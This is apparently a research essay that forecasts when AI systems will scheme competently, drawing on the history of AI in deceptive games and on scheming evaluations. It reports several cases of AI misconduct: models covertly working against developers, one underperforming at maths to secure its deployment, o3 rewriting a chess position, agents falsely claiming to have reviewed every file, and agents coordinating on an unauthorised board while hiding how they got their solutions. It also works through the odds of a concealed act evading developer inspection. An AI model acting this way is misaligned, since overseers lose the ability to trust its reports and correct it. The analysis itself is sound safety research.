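| Feature | In games | In scheming | Games are probably |
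|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The rules state them exactly | The system has to guess what developers would notice and punish | a fast guide |
| Practice | Specialised programs can play millions of rounds against themselves | Nobody provides a practice version, though ordinary training may reward concealment | a fast guide for specialised programs, unclear for general models |
| Feedback | Arrives within minutes or hours | May take weeks or never arrive | a fast guide |
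| Permission to deceive | The rules allow it and opponents expect it | Developers forbid it and may not expect it | unclear |
| Inspection | Opponents see only moves and messages | Developers may read reasoning, logs and internal activity | a fast guide |
| Getting caught | Costs a pot or a game | May end the whole attempt | a fast guide |

Practice matters most for specialised programs. Language models that play poker from a prompt have had no poker self-play, but they have learned from human writing, which covers both poker and fraud. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that the training data includes people's schemes to deceive others and gain power, which models could presumably copy.

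Permission to deceive lets a model use abilities that its honesty training might otherwise suppress, which should make play improve sooner. But it also makes opponents suspicious, so a trick that fails against a wary villager might work on a developer who trusts the model. Models may also hold back even when they have permission. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for game-playing agents in which several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia.

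Inspection is a big difference between these games and scheming. A poker player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate can't be exploited even by an opponent who knows that rate, as long as the cards stay hidden. A developer who can read a model's reasoning may see what the model is trying to hide. In Wang and colleagues' competition, some mafia agents gave themselves away because their private reasoning slipped into their public messages. Several teams fixed this with software that passed on only the public part. A scheming model couldn't count on similar help, because the people it wants to deceive run the software.

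Some arithmetic shows why the cost of getting caught matters. Suppose a schemer has to carry out *n* concealed acts, and each has an independent probability *p* of discovery. Its chance of staying hidden throughout is

(1 − p)^n.

If *p*, the chance of discovery per act, is 1%, a schemer has a 37% chance of getting through 100 acts undetected. To have a 95% chance, it needs a discovery rate of about 0.05% per act, or one in 2,000. By contrast, a pot-sized bluff in poker breaks even when the opponent calls it half the time. The calculation may overstate the schemer's risk, because it assumes that one discovery ends the scheme, and developers may dismiss a single odd result as a mistake. Even so, a system could be an expert bluffer and still be caught too often to succeed as a schemer.

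Most of these differences suggest that AI systems would take longer to reach competent scheming than expert play, but they don't show how much longer. They are weaker evidence about general models, which also had little practice at the games.

### Are the best bluffers also the best liars?

Eight models played both poker and Werewolf in Game Arena, so we can use their results to check whether skill carries over from one game to another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had them play chess, which has no hidden information or talking. The table ranks the eight models using their published scores.

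| Model | Poker | Werewolf | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro led Werewolf but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, and Grok 4 did well at poker and badly at Werewolf. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks,

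ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

For poker and Werewolf, the squared differences add up to 66, so ρ = 1 − 396/504 ≈ 0.21. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to 0.80, which is consistent with a strong positive link, no link or a negative one.

Small changes in the data also move the correlation of 0.21 a lot. It falls to −0.18 without GPT-5 mini, which came last in both games. The two Grok models are only 0.05 percentage points apart in Werewolf, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation from 0.21 to 0.33. Playing more games wouldn't help much, since both rankings already rest on very large numbers of games. The comparison needs more models, about 84 in total, to show that a correlation of 0.21 differs from zero.

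Models' performance in Werewolf matches their performance in chess more closely than their performance in poker. The correlation between Werewolf and chess is 0.62 (−0.15 to 0.92), while the correlation between poker and chess is 0.02 (−0.69 to 0.72). We would expect this if winning at Werewolf depends more on general reasoning than on a special talent for deception. But the intervals overlap widely, and the two Gemini models at the top of both lists come from one developer, so they are not really independent cases. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also conclude that a model's strength isn't consistent across games. They find that the models offering the best value for money are similar in chess and Werewolf but different in poker.

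The Werewolf ratings combine all roles, so a link between poker and lying in particular might not show up in them. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated that replacing another model on a team with Gemini 3 Pro would help in every role, including werewolf.

The models' poker styles also suggest that a tendency to bluff at poker doesn't carry over to skill at Werewolf. Raising again after an opponent opens with a raise can be a bluff. Gemini 3 Pro, the best Werewolf player, reraised with only 6% of its hands, the lowest share of any model. Grok 4, which ranked seventh of eight at Werewolf, reraised with 57%, the highest share, and many of those hands must have been weak. This isn't too surprising, since a program can learn to bluff at poker without any model of other minds, while a werewolf has to persuade other players.

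Wang and colleagues' competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is a weaker source than its size suggests. Although 76 teams submitted 944 agents, Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Mafia, had its own track, and its rankings measured something other than deception. The other three games were Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields; a three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk and then choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other; and Codenames, a cooperative game of word clues.

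At least one agent made an invalid move or a similar error in 50.3% of the Secret Mafia games in the final stage. The top agent in the small-model division made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret a high rank in Secret Mafia mainly as a sign that an agent survived other agents' mistakes.

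Even without the errors, the game may have been a poor test of lying. One team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia was 88 to 96%. If nearly any mafia player wins, win rates do little to distinguish good liars from bad ones.

Some agents tried to protect players who were already out of the game, which suggests they had lost track of what had happened. A schemer with the same weakness would soon contradict its own records. Adding memory didn't reliably help. When one team gave its agent a layer for memory and deduction, the agent's win rate dropped from 25% to 16.7%, and it rose to 45% only after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model. Keeping a long deception consistent may depend on skills that models also need for long, honest tasks.

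The competition also shows that practice can make a model much better at a game than its general ability would suggest. A team called In2AI used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 8 billion parameters, and it came first across the three games other than Secret Mafia, ahead of GPT-5, a much larger model playing from a prompt. Such training can produce narrow skills. Another team's agents learned to beat particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and always betrayed others in the prisoner's dilemma. Skill from this kind of practice is a weak guide to ability outside the game, which is a reason to put less weight on the long record of specialised programs.

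### Deception without instructions

Another way to look for shared causes is to change a model's honesty in one setting and see whether its honesty also changes in another. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. In its game, four agents choose among four rooms. An agent gets 2 points if it is alone in a room with food, 1 point if it shares the room with one other agent, and nothing if three or more agents are there. The fourth room is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. One agent knows which room that is. The prompt tells it that this knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, but doesn't tell it to deceive anyone.

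Eight recent models each played the informed agent in 49 runs, and they behaved deceptively in 73% of the runs overall. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6%. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent while another agent heads for the death room. The two Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another agent. An outright false statement was the main form of deception in one of the 392 runs.

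The game measures a model's inclination to deceive much better than its skill. The informed agent ended up alone with food in 91% of runs, and it made little difference whether it had been honest. The other agents didn't know there was a secret, so deceiving them took hardly any skill. Honest warnings often failed too. Agents that openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that didn't.

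Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 kept deceiving at a high rate. Some of the models that kept deceiving switched from staying silent to lying. Runs with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked.

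Raising the stakes had much less effect. When the prompt added that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's figure changed substantially, falling from 100% to 76%. The effect may have been small because the models treated the deaths as part of a game, and Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of deception might influence a model more in real use.

The best evidence of a shared cause comes from the researchers' attempts to make a model more honest. They took Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that deceived in 86% of runs, and applied two methods that members of their team had helped develop using questions about the model's own conduct, with no game involved. The first, activation steering, pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. As the push got stronger, deception fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and finally zero. The second trains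 the model to answer honestly even when its input has been altered to make that harder, and it reduced deception to 6%. Both methods had earlier worked on impostors in Among Us.

If a change made outside games also makes a model honest inside one, honesty in the two settings probably depends on some of the same internal mechanisms. That supports using games to study whether models are inclined to deceive. It gives less support to using games to estimate when models will become skilled at deception, because a model can become more honest without losing any ability to lie. The result also comes from a single model, and both methods drew on the same training data.

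For forecasting, the more interesting experiment runs in the other direction and tests whether practice at a deceptive game affects honesty elsewhere. Related research gives some reason to expect that it does. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from none, and some gave malicious advice. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) finds that such effects extend to lying under pressure, and that adding as little as 1% misaligned examples to ordinary training data is enough to produce dishonest behaviour.

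None of that training data came from games, and a game might not have the same effect. Insecure code harms the person who asked for it, but everyone playing Werewolf has agreed to the lying, so a model could learn that lying is acceptable only in Werewolf. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model as a werewolf and another as a villager for the same number of games, then giving both the same honesty tests outside the game. The teams in Wang and colleagues' competition trained some suitable agents, but the competition scored only their play.

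### What evaluations of scheming show

Evaluations of scheming itself provide more direct evidence, but they have produced no score comparable to a poker rating. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that five leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could scheme when the situation gave them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes how such tests worked. Researchers gave a model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. The models sometimes acted against the developers. In another test, a model did worse at mathematics after it learned that a good score would prevent its deployment.

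Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such stories for years without asking how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming researchers similarly rely too much on striking transcripts, lack proper comparisons and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in terms that assume intentions.

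An example about dessert shows why comparisons are needed. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert, and the model then reads that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody worries. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, but the scenario sounds much more alarming.

In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the critics do accept that o3 tried to cheat, because it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But they object that the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones.

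These criticisms apply most strongly to claims that models scheme of their own accord. Summerfield and colleagues note that a model that hides its abilities because the prompt told it to may just be following instructions. Such a test is still useful for forecasting skill, since it shows that the model can hide its abilities. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) measures ten scheming tactics in two games, with and without a prompt to scheme. Some of the more sophisticated tactics, such as exploiting another agent's trust, were more prominent with the prompt, so unprompted behavior may understate how well models can scheme.

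The 2024 tests showed that models sometimes deceive on purpose, which is something like legal play by the standards used for games. They didn't show how good the models were at it, because nobody compared the models with human deceivers or gave experienced investigators weeks to catch them. The tests therefore can't be used to date casual or expert level.

When models are trained between tests, it is even harder to tell when they became skilled at scheming. In work from September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to scheme less. Such training might also teach models to conceal scheming, so a lower rate of visible scheming afterwards could mean that they are less inclined to scheme or that they are better at hiding it.

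Research from 2026 addresses some of the complaints about contrived stories. Casey and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents were given the ordinary job of reviewing a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they either claimed to have reviewed everything or concealed the gap. This closely resembles the crude scheming of a model that skips tests and reports that they passed. But some of the false reports may not have been deliberate, since an agent could have lost track of which files it had read.

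They also cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that some had tested ways to hide how they obtained their solutions. No researcher had written a story to tempt them into hiding anything. But investigators could read what the agents had written, so the case shows attempted concealment that failed. Successful concealment would be missing from all of this evidence, so the evidence is much better for dating the start of the interval than the end.

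### Does deception grow with general ability?

Fairly good evidence supports the view that skill at deceptive games carries over to scheming. According to Casey and colleagues, Thilo Hagendorff found in a 2024 paper that language models became able to understand and induce false beliefs around the time of GPT-4. Park and colleagues collected cases of deception from many kinds of AI system, including Cicero. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that in OpenDeception, a test of 11 language models, intentions to deceive and successful deceptions were especially common in larger models. It also reports that in another benchmark, BeHonest, larger models often lied strategically to win games such as Werewolf.

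Newer results are less uniform. *DecepEval* (2026) compares how often models deceive with how well they do on general benchmarks. When agents used software tools and had an inducement to deceive, more capable models generally deceived less. In coding, they had a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, deception rates were often close to 100%, too high to show an effect of capability. In Casey and colleagues' game, the most capable models in the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families were no more honest than the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in its family, deceived in 90% of runs, while Terra, the next one down, deceived in 6%. A difference in general ability can hardly explain that gap.

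These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the newer ones measure how often models deceive, while Hagendorff studied whether they can. Developers can train a capable model to be honest, or accidentally reward it for deceiving, so the rate may rise or fall from one release to the next. The ability to deceive, which game records measure, is more likely to grow as reasoning and memory improve.

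Whether a model's inclination to deceive carries over from games to work is a separate question. Casey and colleagues expect their results to matter in real deployments, where agents also have goals and private information and nobody tells them to deceive. *DecepEval* gives some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived at similar rates across its tasks, but in the game with the death room, Opus 5 deceived in every run and Sonnet 5 in only 59%. Based on the game alone, one would have expected the two models to behave quite differently at work.

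## Turning the intervals into a forecast

The table below lists the intervals from the four domains and adds Stratego as a check. The dates come from each domain's section, and each interval starts with the first system that plausibly played at weak human level. For an open interval, the table gives the time from that start to the last useful evidence.

| Skill | Type of system | Start | End | Interval |
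|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker, two players | Specialised | Loki, 1997 | Polaris, 2008 | 11 years |
| No-limit poker, two players | Specialised | Loki, 1997 | Libratus, 2017 | about 20 years |
| No-limit poker, six players | Specialised | Loki, 1997 | Pluribus, 2019 | 22 years |
| Stratego | Specialised | Probe, 2007 | DeepNash, 2022 | 15 years |
| Diplomacy, moves | Specialised | Albert, 2009 | Diplodocus and Cicero, 2022 | 13 years |
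| Diplomacy, messages | Specialised | Cicero, 2022 | none yet | open, almost 4 years |
| Avalon without conversation | Specialised | DeepRole, 2019 | none yet | open, about 7 years |
| Bargaining in words | Specialised | Lewis and colleagues' program, 2017 | none yet | open, about 9 years |
| Poker | General | GPT-4, 2023 | none yet | open, about 3 years |
| Hidden-role games with conversation | General | first talking agents, 2023 | none yet | open, about 3 years |
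| Bargaining in words | General | 2023 | none yet | open, about 3 years |
| Persuasion by text | General | 2023 | late 2025 | 2 to 3 years |

General models have no row for Diplomacy, because nobody has tested them against people at the full game.

### Why open intervals have to stay in

Averaging only the finished intervals gives too short an estimate, because quick cases finish first. Suppose four skills take 2, 5, 10 and 20 years to develop, and work on all of them began three years ago. Only the two-year skill has finished, so the estimate would be two years, when the true average is just over nine.

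The rows for general models look a lot like this example. A simple way to include the open intervals is to assume that an unfinished interval has the same chance of ending in any year. The best estimate of that chance is the number of finished intervals divided by all the years observed, finished or not:

1/(2.5 + 3 + 3 + 3) ≈ 0.087 per year.

At that rate, the average interval lasts 11.5 years, and half of all intervals end within about 8 years (11.5 × ln 2). Excluding the three open intervals would lower the average to 2.5 years and the halfway point to 1.7 years.

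One finished case is not enough to estimate the rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 years to more than 400. The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic, since a skill that takes years to build is less likely to appear in the first year than in the fifth.

Open intervals can also mislead in the other direction, because some are open only because nobody has run the test. No current model has been tested against expert players in live Werewolf games or against experienced negotiators in price negotiations. If models already perform at expert level in both, there are three finished intervals in 11.5 years, and the average falls to just under four years.

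The open intervals matter less for specialised programs. All three are shorter than the shortest finished interval, which was 11 years, as we would expect if those skills were developing at the usual pace. The five finished intervals have a median of 15 years.

### What the programs cost to compute

Years may be the wrong unit if progress depends mainly on computing power, which has grown at different speeds in different periods. The alternative is to count doublings of computation. If one system took C₁ units and a later one took C₂, they are log₂(C₂/C₁) doublings apart.

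Cepheus, the program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, took about 7.8 million core hours of computation (one core hour is one core working for one hour). *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a cluster of 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, and *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) gives the running time as 68 days, so the total is 4,800 cores × 68 days × 24 hours per day.

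Sources disagree about how much computing Libratus used. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017) puts the total at about 25 million core hours: 13 million for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the blueprint, 3 million for solving the later parts of hands and 3 million for repairing weaknesses. Carnegie Mellon University gives around 15 million, and Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* gives 19 million. The last figure equals the 13 million for experiments and evaluation plus the 6 million for the blueprint, so the three sources may be counting different parts of the work.

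| Program | Computation in advance | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | about 7.8 million core hours | plays a strategy computed in advance |
| Libratus, 2017 | 6 million core hours for the blueprint, up to 25 million in all | 50 machines with 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 12,400 core hours for the blueprint | 2 processors with 28 cores |
| Cicero, 2022 | 256 graphics processors (GPUs) for 100,000 steps, for the language model alone | no comparable figure |

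Cicero's training doesn't fit on the same scale, so subtracting one program's hours from the other's would be meaningless. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a model already trained on internet text, then trained it on Diplomacy messages for 100,000 steps. On 256 GPUs, that would take about 7,100 GPU hours at one second per step, or 71,000 at ten. Cicero's planner was trained separately, and the instructions for its code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, again specify 256 GPUs. A GPU also does far more work per hour than a processor core.

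### Fewer computations for a harder game

Pluribus played a harder game than Libratus. Libratus could search to the end of a hand once the hand was far enough along, but Brown and Sandholm explain that this becomes prohibitively expensive as the number of players grows. DeepStack's method, which estimates values from what each player might believe, also gets more expensive with more players. Yet the blueprint for Pluribus took 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Measured from one blueprint to the other, the number of doublings is

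log₂(12,400/6,000,000) ≈ −8.9.

Carnegie Mellon's total for Libratus gives −10.2 doublings, and Brown and Sandholm's gives −11.0. The hardware used during play shrank by a factor of 50, or −5.6 doublings. The evidence that Libratus wins is still stronger, but Pluribus also reached expert level, so this difference in evidence can hardly explain a 480-fold drop in computation.

Better methods made the difference. Pluribus searched only a few steps ahead, so it could leave much of the detail out of its blueprint. It also learned faster from self-play, partly because it gave early rounds less weight. In the original version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the random first round still has a weight of 1/T in the regret totals after T rounds. Early in training, Pluribus instead weighted each round by its number, which reduces the first round's share to 2/(T(T + 1)). After 1,000 rounds, that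 share is about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000, so the program spends less time undoing its early mistakes. Pluribus also skipped very poor actions in 95% of rounds.

Similarly, in Stratego, Ataraxos beat the world champion after training that cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. Ataraxos is the stronger program, yet its training cost was about nine doublings lower.

Better methods also explain much of the earlier progress in poker. In 2005 the largest poker game solved, an invented one called Rhode Island hold'em, had 3.94 million distinct decision points. By 2015 Bowling and colleagues had solved limit hold'em, which has 13.8 trillion when equivalent positions are counted once. The size of the largest solved game had therefore doubled almost 22 times in ten years. If computers doubled in power every two years, faster hardware accounts for five of those doublings. Larger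 clusters contributed, but so did new algorithms, which needed less memory and fewer calculations. The running totals for limit hold'em would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, and compression reduced this to less than 11.

A forecast in doublings of compute can't be based on a fixed amount of compute for expert poker, because that amount depends on when the system is built and which methods its developers know.

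### Doublings for language models

For general models, the natural measure is training compute, the total computation used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it has grown roughly fivefold a year for leading models, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. The 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 then contain

2.75 × 2.3 ≈ 6.4 doublings.

Over the same period, the loss to GTO Wizard AI halved about 3.1 times, or once for every two doublings.

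The figure of 6.4 is only nominal, because it comes from applying an industry-wide trend to two particular models. There is no public estimate of the compute behind closed 2026 models such as GPT-5.3, so OpenAI might have used much more or much less than the trend implies.

Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. GPT-5.4's loss at its highest reasoning setting was about 2.9 halvings below GPT-4's, and 1.7 of those came from letting the model reason before acting. In Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-4 played its 5,000 hands in 13 hours, while GPT-5.3 at its highest setting took 446. Running time is a poor measure of computation because servers differ, but a 34-fold increase suggests that much of the extra computation came after training. Developers also improved training methods between the two models, and as Pluribus shows, better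 methods can matter more than several doublings of compute.

### Forecasting Diplomacy from poker

We can test the method on cases whose outcome we know. Suppose a forecaster in July 2019, just after Pluribus's results came out, had wanted to predict when programs would choose Diplomacy moves at expert level, which happened in 2022. The forecaster would have had all the poker intervals, but would still have had to choose where Diplomacy's interval began.

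| Start in Diplomacy | Poker intervals applied | Forecasts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat, 1988 | from Orac: 24, 33 and 35 years | 2012, 2021, 2023 | 10 years early, 1 early, 1 late |
| Albert, 2009 | from Loki: 11, 20 and 22 years | 2020, 2029, 2031 | 2 years early, 7 late, 9 late |
| DipNet, 2019 | from Loki: 11, 20 and 22 years | 2030, 2039, 2041 | 8, 17 and 19 years late |
| DipNet, 2019 | last stretch: 1 year and 20 months | 2020, about 2021 | 2 years early, about 1 early |

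The forecasts are most accurate where the starting points match. Diplomat and Orac were both early attempts of uncertain strength, and two of the three forecasts from them are within a year of the right answer. A forecaster in 2019 would already have known that the third, 2012, was wrong. DipNet was already strong when it appeared (Bakhtin and colleagues call it a massive improvement over the best handcrafted program), so applying poker's whole interval from Loki's level produces errors of up to 19 years. The short final stretch of poker's progress fits DipNet much better.

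This is encouraging only if a forecaster can tell how good the starting system is. In 2019 no rating placed DipNet and Loki on one scale, and the right match is easier to see in hindsight. Stratego gives a similar spread of forecasts, with less room for choice. Counting 11, 20 and 22 years from Probe's first title predicts expert play in 2018, 2027 and 2029. It came in 2022.

### Forecasting language-model poker from specialised poker

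If general models took as long as specialised programs, the 20 years from Loki to Libratus would put expert play by a prompted model in 2043. That forecast can't be tested yet, but the same method can be tested on a lower level of play. GPT-5.3 did about as well against GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner. Specialised programs reached that level at most 21 years after Loki, and adding 21 years to GPT-4's release in 2023 gives 2044. GPT-5.3 came only 33 months after GPT-4, so the forecast was about 18 years late and the interval was seven to eight times too long. The error is even larger considering that GPT-4 started from a lower level than Loki.

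Counting in doublings would have given a more accurate forecast. If computing power doubled every two years in the specialised era, it doubled 10.5 times in 21 years. At the language-model rate of 2.3 doublings a year, the same number would take about four and a half years, which predicts autumn 2027, less than two years late.

This success deserves little weight. The two-year doubling time is a general assumption about hardware, not a record of what poker researchers used, and the count for GPT-5.3 is nominal. Language models had also learned from written poker strategy, which would have helped them improve faster at any level of compute, and the comparison with Slumbot is rough. Still, these problems are too small to explain an error of 18 years, so calendar intervals from specialised programs are a bad guide to general models, at least at poker.

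A forecast can also be too early. Libratus came 20 months after Claudico, and a forecast that assumed the same interval after GPT-4 would have put expert play by late 2024. In May 2026, the best model playing from a plain prompt was still losing heavily.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Expert opinion offers another comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. Each respondent saw a random selection from a list of 32 milestones, and 37 respondents estimated when AI would "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker".

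Half the respondents named the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while the others gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 3.6 years, around the start of 2020.

The accuracy of the researchers' poker estimate depends on which match counts. No program has won the World Series, which is a tournament at full tables. The closest test is Pluribus's six-player match, which Brown and Sandholm reported in July 2019, and by that standard the estimate was at least half a year too late. If Libratus's two-player win in January 2017 counts, it was about three years too late. The researchers were probably too cautious about StarCraft as well. Their six-year estimate pointed to 2022, and a program beat a strong professional in 2018, although the survey's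 milestone was beating the best players at least half the time.

These forecasts are good compared with an older one. Bowling and colleagues recall that Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who worked on solving such games, wrote in the late 1990s that researchers were "nowhere close" to solving full-scale poker and probably never would. Within about 17 years, Cepheus had solved a version that people play.

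By 2016 poker AI was close to beating specialists, and people could see roughly how close because Claudico had lost to them by a known margin a year earlier. A forecast from a simple reference class would have been about as accurate. Polaris took about a year to turn a narrow defeat at limit poker into a win, and adding a year to Claudico's defeat predicts spring 2016, about eight months too early.

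The survey gives less reason to trust forecasts of distant or vaguely defined events. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. When they asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is logically almost equivalent, it reached 50% after 122 years. A survey about competent scheming would probably have the same problem, since researchers don't agree on a definition and no score measures models' progress. Grace and colleagues also mention a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations, which is a reason to calculate a base rate before asking anyone's opinion.

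### A start date for crude scheming

A forecast for scheming needs a start and an end for the interval. We can adapt the standard for expert play to define the end, and say that a system schemes competently when experienced investigators, using developers' usual tools, catch it no more often than they would catch a skilled human deceiver with the same access. Nobody has run such a test, but someone could.

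The forecast could plausibly start from any of three dates. Around 2023, GPT-4 and similar models could induce false beliefs in tests, but that is only one component of scheming. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that five leading models could covertly work against their developers when the situation gave them a reason to. In August 2026, METR described attempts at concealment that no researcher had staged.

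December 2024 is the best of these start dates for a central forecast. It is the earliest date with documented behaviour of the right kind in several models from different developers, and most of the game intervals begin the same way. But the tests showed something closer to legal play than to weak human level. If models reached weak human level later, the interval should start later, so August 2026 is the alternative start date.

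### The forecast step by step

Adding each finished interval to December 2024 gives these dates for competent scheming:

- persuasion by general models, 2.5 years: mid-2027
- limit poker, 11 years: late 2035
- Diplomacy moves, 13 years: late 2037
- Stratego, 15 years: late 2039
- two-player no-limit poker, 20 years: late 2044
- six-player no-limit poker, 22 years: late 2046

The date for general models leaves out their three open intervals, so the constant yearly chance of 1/11.5 is better for them. For specialised programs, each of the five finished intervals can count equally.

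General models should get most of the weight, because scheming will probably come from them and because specialised intervals did so badly at predicting language-model poker. But the general class has only one finished case, and direct training that happened to reward concealment could make progress resemble that of a specialised program. A split of 75% to 25% reflects this, though nothing in the data requires exactly that split. The chance that competent scheming has arrived within *t* years of the start is then

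F(t) = 0.75 × (1 − e^(−t/11.5)) + 0.25 × S(t),

where S(t) is the share of the five specialised intervals that last no longer than *t*. After five years, at the end of 2029, S is still zero and the chance is 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26%. After 11 years, the general class contributes 46% and the first specialised interval adds 5%. The total passes one half, so the median forecast is late 2035. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from mid-2026 to early 2048.

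The formula also gives an 11% chance that competent scheming had already arrived by October 2026. That figure comes mostly from assuming that arrival is as likely in the first year as in any other, and it is probably too high. But the evidence can't rule out such an early arrival, since successful scheming would leave no record.

The next table changes one or two choices at a time.

| Choice | Median forecast |
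|---|---|
| Central case | late 2035 |
| Start in August 2026 | August 2037 |
| Equal weight for the two classes | late 2037 |
| Specialised programs only | late 2039 |
| General models only | late 2032 |
| Central weights, without the open intervals | autumn 2027 |
| Specialised programs only, in compute doublings | early 2028 |
| Last stretches only (1 year, 20 months and 3 years) | August 2026 |

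Moving the start date or reweighting the classes changes the answer by up to four years. Leaving out the open intervals or counting in doublings brings it forward by about eight years. The row for doublings converts the specialised median of 15 years into 7.5 doublings, at one every two years, and then assumes 2.3 doublings a year. It would be a mistake to treat 7.5 as a property of deception, even though counting in doublings looks attractive after the test on language-model poker. Pluribus and Ataraxos show that the number of doublings a skill needs can fall below zero when methods improve.

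For general models, counting in compute doublings or in years gives the same forecast as long as training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000, over the median of 8 years, which looks hard to afford. If growth slowed to one doubling a year from the start date, the same 18.5 doublings would take until 2043.

None of these dates accounts for the differences between games and scheming. Most of those differences, such as inspection by developers and the consequences of getting caught, suggest that competent scheming will come later, but no study has measured how much later.

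### Common errors

A forecaster who chooses endpoints after seeing the results can get almost any interval. Even one decision can matter a lot in the general class, where the only finished interval is persuasion. If we exclude it because the persuaders had no secret aim to protect, there are no finished intervals in nine years of observation. The best estimate of the yearly chance becomes zero, and we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below 3/9, so the average interval is at least three years. Forecasters should therefore decide what counts as competent scheming before anyone claims that a system has reached it.

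Counting only famous successes such as Libratus has much the same effect as dropping open intervals, but it is harder to notice because games that researchers tried for a few years and gave up on don't appear in any table. One remedy might be to date all 32 milestones in Grace and colleagues' survey. They were written down before anyone knew which ones AI would reach, so the count would include the slow ones and the failures.

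People often mistake the short final stretch before expert play for the whole progression from novice to expert, because the final stretch makes the news. Using only the final stretches to forecast scheming puts the median in August 2026, which has already passed. They would be the right reference class only if the models of December 2024 were already close to expert at scheming, as Claudico was at poker, and Apollo Research's tests couldn't show that they were.

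Related games also provide less evidence than the number of rows suggests. All three poker intervals start with Loki. Noam Brown worked on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, and Bakhtin and colleagues' planner for Cicero builds on the regret-minimising methods that poker programs used. If *n* intervals have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information about the mean as

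n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With five intervals and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two. The correlation is a guess, but the general-model intervals are hardly more independent, since all four begin with GPT-4 or models from the same year. The specialised intervals fall between 11 and 22 years, which looks like a fairly tight range. With so few independent cases behind it, the next interval could easily fall outside.
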